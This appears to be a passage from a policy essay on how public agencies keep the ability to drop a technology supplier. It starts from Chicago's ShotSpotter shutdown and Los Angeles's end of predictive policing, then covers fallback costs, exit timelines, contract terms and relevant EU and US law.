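Chicago had time to prepare for the loss of ShotSpotter, its gunshot detection system. In February 2024 the City of Chicago (2024) announced that it would shut the system down on 22 September. Before then, police were to reorganise the centres that handled the alerts, train officers and develop other responses to gun violence. Residents could still report gunfire by calling 911, as they had before and during the use of ShotSpotter.

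The strongest evidence on police time comes from the years when ShotSpotter was introduced. Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, compared police districts that received it at different dates. After a district received it, officers were 22% slower to set off for 911 calls unrelated to gunfire and arrived 13% later, and an arrest became 9% less likely. In a 2024 draft, they estimated that alerts took up 75 officer-hours a day, or about nine full shifts. The delay in arriving was about two minutes. Officers did not record about 45% of arrival times, but the dispatch times were complete and showed the same pattern.

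If the alerts slowed police down, ending them should have sped police up. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that officers reached urgent calls other than gunshots 4.2 minutes faster in areas that used to have sensors. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) objects that this figure compares a spring and summer with an autumn and winter, when fewer people call.

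The project also made a fairer comparison, between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. Response times fell by 2.36 minutes in areas that had lost ShotSpotter and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere. The difference of 1.26 minutes roughly matches the delay that Topper and Ferrazares found. But the areas differ in other ways, and the project's director, Robert Vargas, wrote that he had not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

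City Journal also doubts that 2,000 to 3,000 alerts a month could matter much when there are 30,000 to 50,000 urgent calls. But the alerts could matter if they came when few officers were free. Topper and Ferrazares found the longest delays on days when fewer officers were on duty and at hours with more alerts.

None of this shows whether police now take longer to reach shooting victims. According to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026), Vargas could not compare response times for gunshots because police records did not always distinguish ShotSpotter alerts from 911 calls.

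### Did the shutdown cost lives?

Homicides fell by 32% in the areas that had lost the sensors. But murders were also falling across the United States, and Chicago had more than 500 homicides in 2024, so faster help might still have prevented dozens of deaths despite a fall that large.

Chau, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Evaluation Beyond Significance Testing*, looked for such deaths in the years before the shutdown. Using records of more than 41,000 people shot in Chicago since 2010, they compared victims on either side of the borders between districts with and without ShotSpotter. Hecke (2026) reports in *Study*, an article for the local news site CWB Chicago, that victims on the ShotSpotter side were less likely to die. The difference would amount to about 49 lives a year, but it could be due to chance. Settling the matter by the usual statistical standard would take about 87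 years of Chicago's data.

A mayor cannot wait 87 years, so Chau and colleagues estimated the chance that ShotSpotter's benefits exceeded its costs. The contract cost about $9 million a year, and the US government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so preventing one death a year would cover it. The estimates ranged from 70% to 99.6%, and the higher figure assumes that ShotSpotter did not cause more shootings.

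This is a good argument against treating "not statistically significant" as "no effect". But the contract price leaves out officers' time. Officers who answered alerts were not available for other emergencies, and a study of shooting victims does not include anyone who died of a heart attack or a stabbing while waiting for help.

Research summarised by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, found that ShotSpotter brought police to gunfire faster but did not reduce the number of people shot. Faster arrival could still save lives, because a victim may survive if an officer arrives early with a tourniquet.

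How much a gunshot detection system adds depends on how often nobody calls 911. During a year-long pilot in Durham, North Carolina, people called 911 about 50 of 52 serious incidents, while ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*. But calls can come late. In October 2026, on a Chicago block that ShotSpotter used to cover, a 19-year-old man and a 15-year-old boy lay badly wounded in a crashed car for eight minutes before police were sent, according to Hecke's *2 critically injured shooting victims wait 8 minutes for someone to call* (2026).

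Many Chicago residents want a gunshot detection system back. In November 2026, nearly 72% of voters urged the mayor to replace ShotSpotter (WTTW News, *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System*, 2026). Two weeks later, the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026).

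The council would know more today if the city had first turned the system off in six of its 12 districts, chosen at random, and labelled every gunshot report by its source. Unlike a ransomware attack, a planned shutdown allows this kind of test.

### When Los Angeles dropped crime prediction

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol's software in April 2020. The chief, Michel Moore, attributed the decision to the pandemic's pressure on the budget, though campaigners had long argued that the software led to heavier policing of black and Latino neighbourhoods.

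The department moved to what it called data-informed, community-focused policing. Commanders still used crime data to choose where to send officers, but they were also supposed to consult residents about local problems. Critics said this kept much of the old approach under a new name.

Los Angeles could do this at short notice because choosing patrol areas by hand was familiar work, and analysts there had done it during the earlier trial. The change's effect on crime is hard to determine because the pandemic altered daily life in the same weeks.

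### What a fallback is worth

Chicago's fallback cost almost nothing extra, because the city needs a 911 service anyway. Most agencies have to pay to keep an old method usable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital trust spends £150,000 a year on data copies, practice days and somebody to organise them. A month without its main system would cost £6 million without a fallback and £2 million with one. The fallback would be worth paying for if the chance of such an outage were above 3.75% a year, or about once in 27 years.

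A trust that wrote the instructions but never practised them might spend £50,000 a year and save only £500,000 in an outage. The chance of an outage would then have to exceed 10% a year for the fallback to save more than it costs, so the cheaper fallback could easily be worse value.

Some functions need more protection than this sum suggests, because the harm happens before anybody can put it right.

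| Function | Simpler method | Is a lower standard acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning next month's operations | Spreadsheets | Yes, for weeks |
| Listing patients who can go home | Paper and telephone calls | Yes, for days, though beds will free up more slowly |
| Giving blood in an emergency | Type O for patients whose type is unknown | A higher cost is acceptable, but a greater risk of the wrong blood is not |
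| Hiding informants' names from most officers | Lock the files to all but a few named people | No; officers should lose access before informants lose protection |
| Warning of a missile attack | A second warning system with its own sensors and network | No |

An army cannot fall back on paper to warn it of missiles. If it relies on one company's software for this, it needs a second system that is already running, and has to count the second system's price as part of the cost of the first.

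## What would reversibility require?

A fallback helps an agency through an outage, but leaving a contract requires reversibility, the ability to undo a decision to rely on a system within a known time and cost, without losing an essential function. Officials can call almost any contract reversible if they don't have to say how long leaving would take, so it helps to turn the definition into conditions an auditor could check.

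| Condition | What the agency should be able to show | An answer that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Exit time | The months from deciding to leave to switching the old system off, with evidence from a trial | "We have a break clause" |
| Exit cost | A dated estimate, and where the money would come from | "It would be expensive" |
| Functions kept | A list of essential functions and the longest interruption each can bear | "Services will continue" |
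| Who can order it | A named official who can give notice and spend the exit budget | "Ministers would decide at the time" |

The conditions affect one another. Extra teams can move a system faster but cost more, so the agency should estimate time and cost in the same plan. An official who may give notice but has no money for a replacement cannot in practice order an exit. The agency can permit the same interruptions that its fallback plan for outages allows.

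### How long the old system has to keep running

An agency can leave safely only if the old system runs until the new one has taken over. After deciding to leave, it therefore needs:

months of continued service ≥ procurement + migration + parallel running

Suppose a police force needs 18 months to choose a new supplier, nine to move its data and applications, and three for parallel running, when staff use both systems and compare the answers. It needs the old system for all 30 months. If the old supplier can stop three months after receiving notice, and the force starts looking for a replacement only when it gives notice, the old service could end 27 months before the switch is complete.

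With a three-year contract, the result depends on when the force starts.

| The force starts to look for a replacement | New system takes over | Gap after the contract ends |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Month 36 | None |
| Month 12 | Month 42 | 6 months |
| Month 33, when notice is due | Month 63 | 27 months |

To avoid a gap, the force would have to start looking for a replacement after six months, before it knew much about how well the system worked. If the move took a fifth longer than planned, the force would have to start looking on the day it signed. The NHS had the same problem with its break clause.

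A longer notice period would help only if it bound the supplier. If the force had to give 30 months' notice, it would have to commit to leaving before it had a replacement, and it would pay for all 30 months even if the new system was ready early. A better contract would let the customer stop at short notice but oblige the supplier to continue for up to 30 months if asked, even when the supplier wants to end the contract.

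The force can also shorten the stages. If it already had a second supplier under a framework agreement, procurement might take six months instead of 18, and the total would fall to 18 months.

### Contract terms and what they buy

The wording below is a starting point for a lawyer, and the numbers are invented.

| Term | Possible wording | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Full export | Once a year and on request, the supplier exports the data, cleaning rules, ontology and permissions, and explains every field | A new supplier can start from working definitions |
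| Rights in custom applications | The agency may use, change and pass on any application it paid for, including the source code | Developers can adapt applications instead of designing them again |
| Continued service | The supplier keeps the system running for up to 30 months after the agency decides to leave, on the same terms | Time to buy and test a replacement |
| Help with leaving | The supplier provides up to 2,000 days of engineers' time at £900 a day | A bill of at most £1.8 million, agreed while the agency can still choose somebody else |
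| Capped renewal price | The price of the same service for the same number of users rises no faster than inflation | A limit on what the supplier can charge because leaving is hard |
| Notice of model changes | The supplier gives 60 days' notice and keeps the old model available until the agency has tested the new one | A way back from a bad update |

The right to a custom application is worth less if the application relies on parts of the supplier's platform. The agency should also ask for a written description of what each of those parts does, so that another company can build a substitute. A supplier can reasonably refuse to hand over its core software, but it has a much weaker claim to rules that the agency's own staff wrote.

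A price cap can fail if it applies to a named product, because the supplier may keep that product cheap and put every improvement into a new one that the cap does not cover. A cap on a function, such as "a list of free beds, updated every five minutes", is harder to evade. The supplier could still save money by providing a worse service, so the cap also needs a performance standard.

A supplier may also give less help with the switch than it promised, because it has little reason to send its best engineers to a customer it is losing. The agency could hold back part of the final payment until the new system has loaded the export and passed its tests.

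### What the agency should hold itself

An agency can use these rights more easily if it already holds some of what it would need. It can keep its data in storage it controls, in an open format that several companies' programs can read. It should also keep a record of what the data means. A column called "status" with values from 1 to 6 will export correctly, but it is useless to a new supplier who does not know that 4 means "waiting for transport".

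The agency should keep its own copy of the logs that show who opened each record and which version of a model gave each answer. If the only copy is on the supplier's platform, a police force that leaves it may be unable to investigate an improper search made two years earlier.

Staff should sign in through accounts and roles that the agency manages. On the day it changes suppliers, the agency can then give each detective the same role in the new system and shut out the old supplier's engineers without the supplier's help.

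Making AI models interchangeable takes regular work. Maven could connect to other models, but its prompts and workflows tied it to Claude. An agency can store its prompts with a set of test cases and run them on a second model every few months. If the usual model gets 96% of the cases right and the second gets 94%, the agency can expect to lose roughly two percentage points of accuracy if it is forced to switch. The drawback is that staff may have to avoid useful features that only one of the models offers.

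### Moving one function a year

An exit plan is mostly guesswork until somebody has tried part of it. Each year the agency should move one real function to another system, have staff use it for their normal work, and record how long the move took.

For example, a force with 40 functions might find that one team needs six weeks to move one of them. Moving all 40 would take one team 240 weeks, so six teams would need 40 weeks, or about nine months. If the next year's trial took ten weeks, the same six teams would need about 15 months, and the force would have to add six months to its exit time. It would have learned this from one small trial, while it still had time to change the contract.

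This estimate is crude because functions differ in difficulty and often depend on one another. The first trial will also include one-time work, such as setting up the second system. Somebody other than the supplier should choose which function to move, ideally at random from the essential ones, or the agency may time its easiest move every year.

In a trial exit, the supplier's engineers should give only the help that the contract promises, since the agency may not get extra help in a real one. The team should record the time, the cost, the wrong answers and every question that only the supplier could answer. Those questions show what is missing from the export or from the agency's own knowledge.

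Rehearsing the replacement of a classified system is harder, because the second system needs approval before it can hold real data. That approval may take most of the first year, but the agency would at least find out how long it takes. After the rehearsal, the agency could move the function back or leave it with the second supplier, which would give that supplier some experience of the agency's work.

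### What the law already demands

Four sets of rules in Europe and the United States, all in force in early December 2026, require parts of this.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main requirement | Public security bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | Suppliers of cloud services and online software to customers in the EU | Let customers switch and take their data | Leaves national powers over public security and defence unaffected |
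| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Keep a tested plan for leaving each important technology supplier | Outside its scope |
| US memorandum M-25-22 | Federal agencies that buy AI | Put terms against lock-in into contracts | Exempts intelligence agencies and national security systems |
| US modular open-systems law | Defence programmes | Design systems so that parts can be replaced | Applies to the military |

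The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, allows a supplier to require at most two months' notice from a customer that wants to switch. The supplier then has 30 days to complete the move while keeping the service running, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer may extend this period once, for as long as it considers appropriate.

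That last right could be very valuable to an agency with the 30-month timetable. A customer has to give the new supplier's details when it switches, so the agency would probably need to finish its 18 months of procurement first. It could then extend the move to allow for the nine months of migration and three of parallel running. The act would therefore cover those 12 months, but the agency would have to rely on its contract during procurement.

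From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for the switch itself. They can still charge their normal fees until the contract ends, and a fixed-term contract may include a proportionate penalty for leaving early.

Under the act, the export has to include the data the customer put in and got out, but suppliers need not hand over their intellectual property or trade secrets. Whether an agency can take its ontology therefore depends on who owns it under the contract. Only suppliers of basic computing infrastructure have to help customers get the same functions working elsewhere, so the duty does not extend to a sensemaking system, which is much more than infrastructure. The act also makes suppliers disclose which of their services are very complex or costly to leave, and a buyer should ask every bidder for this list before signing.

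Some of these duties do not apply to a service that a supplier has mostly built for one customer and does not sell widely. This exemption may grow, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to free suppliers from most of the switching rules for contracts signed by 12 September 2025 if they had adapted most of the service to the customer's needs. *Regulating Data* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that in June 2026 two committees of the European Parliament wanted to delete this change. They feared that it would entrench existing suppliers and that companies would relabel standard products as custom-made. Many sensemaking systems are heavily adapted, so the outcome could matter a great deal to the agencies that use them.

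EU governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still have to negotiate with the Parliament. The package would also provide standard clauses for cloud contracts, according to *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* from the European Parliament. Agencies could use these clauses instead of writing their own.

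Armies and intelligence services cannot count on the Data Act, because it does not affect member states' powers over public security, defence or national security. Whether police forces can rely on it is less clear and may depend on what they use the system for. The NHS and the Metropolitan Police are outside the EU, so they too would have to get these rights by contract.

DORA comes closest to the timing rule. Under one of its technical standards, a financial firm needs a documented exit plan for each contract that supports an important function. The firm must periodically review and test the plan, whose schedule must be "compatible with the exit and termination terms" of the contract. A bank that needed 30 months to leave but had a right to only three months of service would fail this requirement. The firm must also keep enough skill in-house to oversee the supplier, and name a senior manager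 or role responsible for monitoring the contract.

DORA (text on EUR-Lex) requires such contracts to include a transition period, long enough for the complexity of the service, in which the supplier keeps providing it. Regulators also consider the cost and time of migration when they decide which suppliers are critical to the financial system. These rules don't apply to hospitals or police forces, but these institutions could copy DORA's wording into their next contracts.

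The US Office of Management and Budget oversees federal agencies for the president. Its memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells agencies to include contract terms that protect against lock-in. These can cover the transfer of knowledge, portable data and models, rights to code and models that the supplier produces under the contract, and clear prices. Agencies must also be able to test the system regularly with data that the supplier has not seen.

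The memorandum applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that they extend after that date. It only encourages agencies to require a way to return to an earlier version of a system, and only asks them to consider requiring notice of new features. Under the memorandum, planning for a handover starts once an agency has decided not to extend a contract, which may be far too late. The exemption for national security systems probably covers Maven on classified networks, but the rules would normally apply to an immigration case-management system that uses AI.

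**The modular open-systems law** is the only one of the four written for defence. Section 4401 of title 10 of the US Code, as published by GovInfo, requires the military to design its programmes so that it can add, remove or replace major parts separately. Where no suitable common standard exists, the supplier must describe the connections between parts in machine-readable form and document what they mean, down to the function of a single field. This documentation would prevent the problem of the unexplained "status" column.

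However, the duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", so much depends on the official who decides what is practicable. For the largest programmes, that official must put the finding in writing before full development begins, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*. The detailed rules on connections were written for weapons, and the Pentagon may choose whether to extend them to other software. A commander's data platform could therefore formally meet the general duty but still lack the documents a new supplier would need.

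### Price, bidders and urgent work

Suppliers will charge for some of these terms. The ministry in the earlier example faced a £60 million cost to leave its supplier, and a rival charged £30 million a year. Suppose better terms halve the cost of leaving but raise the annual price by 5%, or £1.5 million. If the ministry and its supplier split the cost of leaving evenly, the lower cost saves the ministry about £2.1 million a year on renewal, a net gain of about £600,000 a year even if it never leaves. If the terms raise the price by 10%, the ministry loses about £900,000 a year, and the terms are worth buying only if it values the ability to leave at more than that.

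The gain is smaller if fierce competition for the initial contract would have given the ministry a discount that offset later prices. The ministry can find out how much each term adds to the cost by asking bidders to price the contract with and without it.

Strict terms may also deter companies. A small firm may be unable to promise 30 months of continued service, or to risk a large fixed-price commitment to help a customer leave. The European Commission's proposed changes to the Data Act include a separate exemption for smaller suppliers. An agency could ask small firms for the export and the rights to custom applications, which cost them less. It could also arrange for a third party to hold a copy of the source code in case the firm fails.

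But contracts that are hard to exit can also attract few bidders. Amazon's cloud business was the only bidder for a ten-year, £472 million contract with the British tax authority in March 2026, Computer Weekly reported. MPs cited the contract as a market failure, though one case cannot show why rivals stayed away. They also wanted the government to publish the break clauses and licensing terms in its cloud contracts. Other companies would then know when to prepare a bid and what they would have to replace.

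The objection about speed has official support. Greg Barbaccia, the US federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes", as quoted by the White House (2025). Congress later pushed for faster defence buying too, according to *FY 2026 NDAA*, a guide to the annual defence act by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But Barbaccia made that remark while welcoming new rules that included the OMB memorandum, so he evidently did not think terms against lock-in had to cause delay.

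Most of the delay comes from negotiating terms from scratch, which an agency can avoid by preparing them before a crisis. In an emergency, it could skip competitive bidding but keep the export clause, and set the contract to expire after six months. It could also forbid adding new teams or databases until the full terms are in place. The software would start work just as quickly, but leaving would not become harder in the meantime.

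### When an agency might accept being tied

Some systems do not justify the expense of preparing an exit. A 30-month exit plan is useless for a system that an army plans to scrap in two years. A small tool that staff could drop tomorrow does not need a yearly trial. Even the Data Act's preamble says that making services work together calls for a cost-benefit analysis.

Sometimes there is only one supplier, as may be true of a missile warning system that depends on unusual sensors. An army that refused to buy it would have no warning at all, so it should probably accept depending on that supplier, as long as it has a backup. An alliance may want all its members on one system so that they can share information about the battlefield, and a member that kept the ability to leave might weaken the system for the rest. Rehearsing a switch can also be risky. Moving informants' files to a second system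 as a trial would create another place they could leak from, so police could rehearse with invented files instead.

An agency that accepts such dependence should record why, what leaving would cost and when it will review the decision. A named official should sign this record before the contract is signed, while the agency can still easily refuse.
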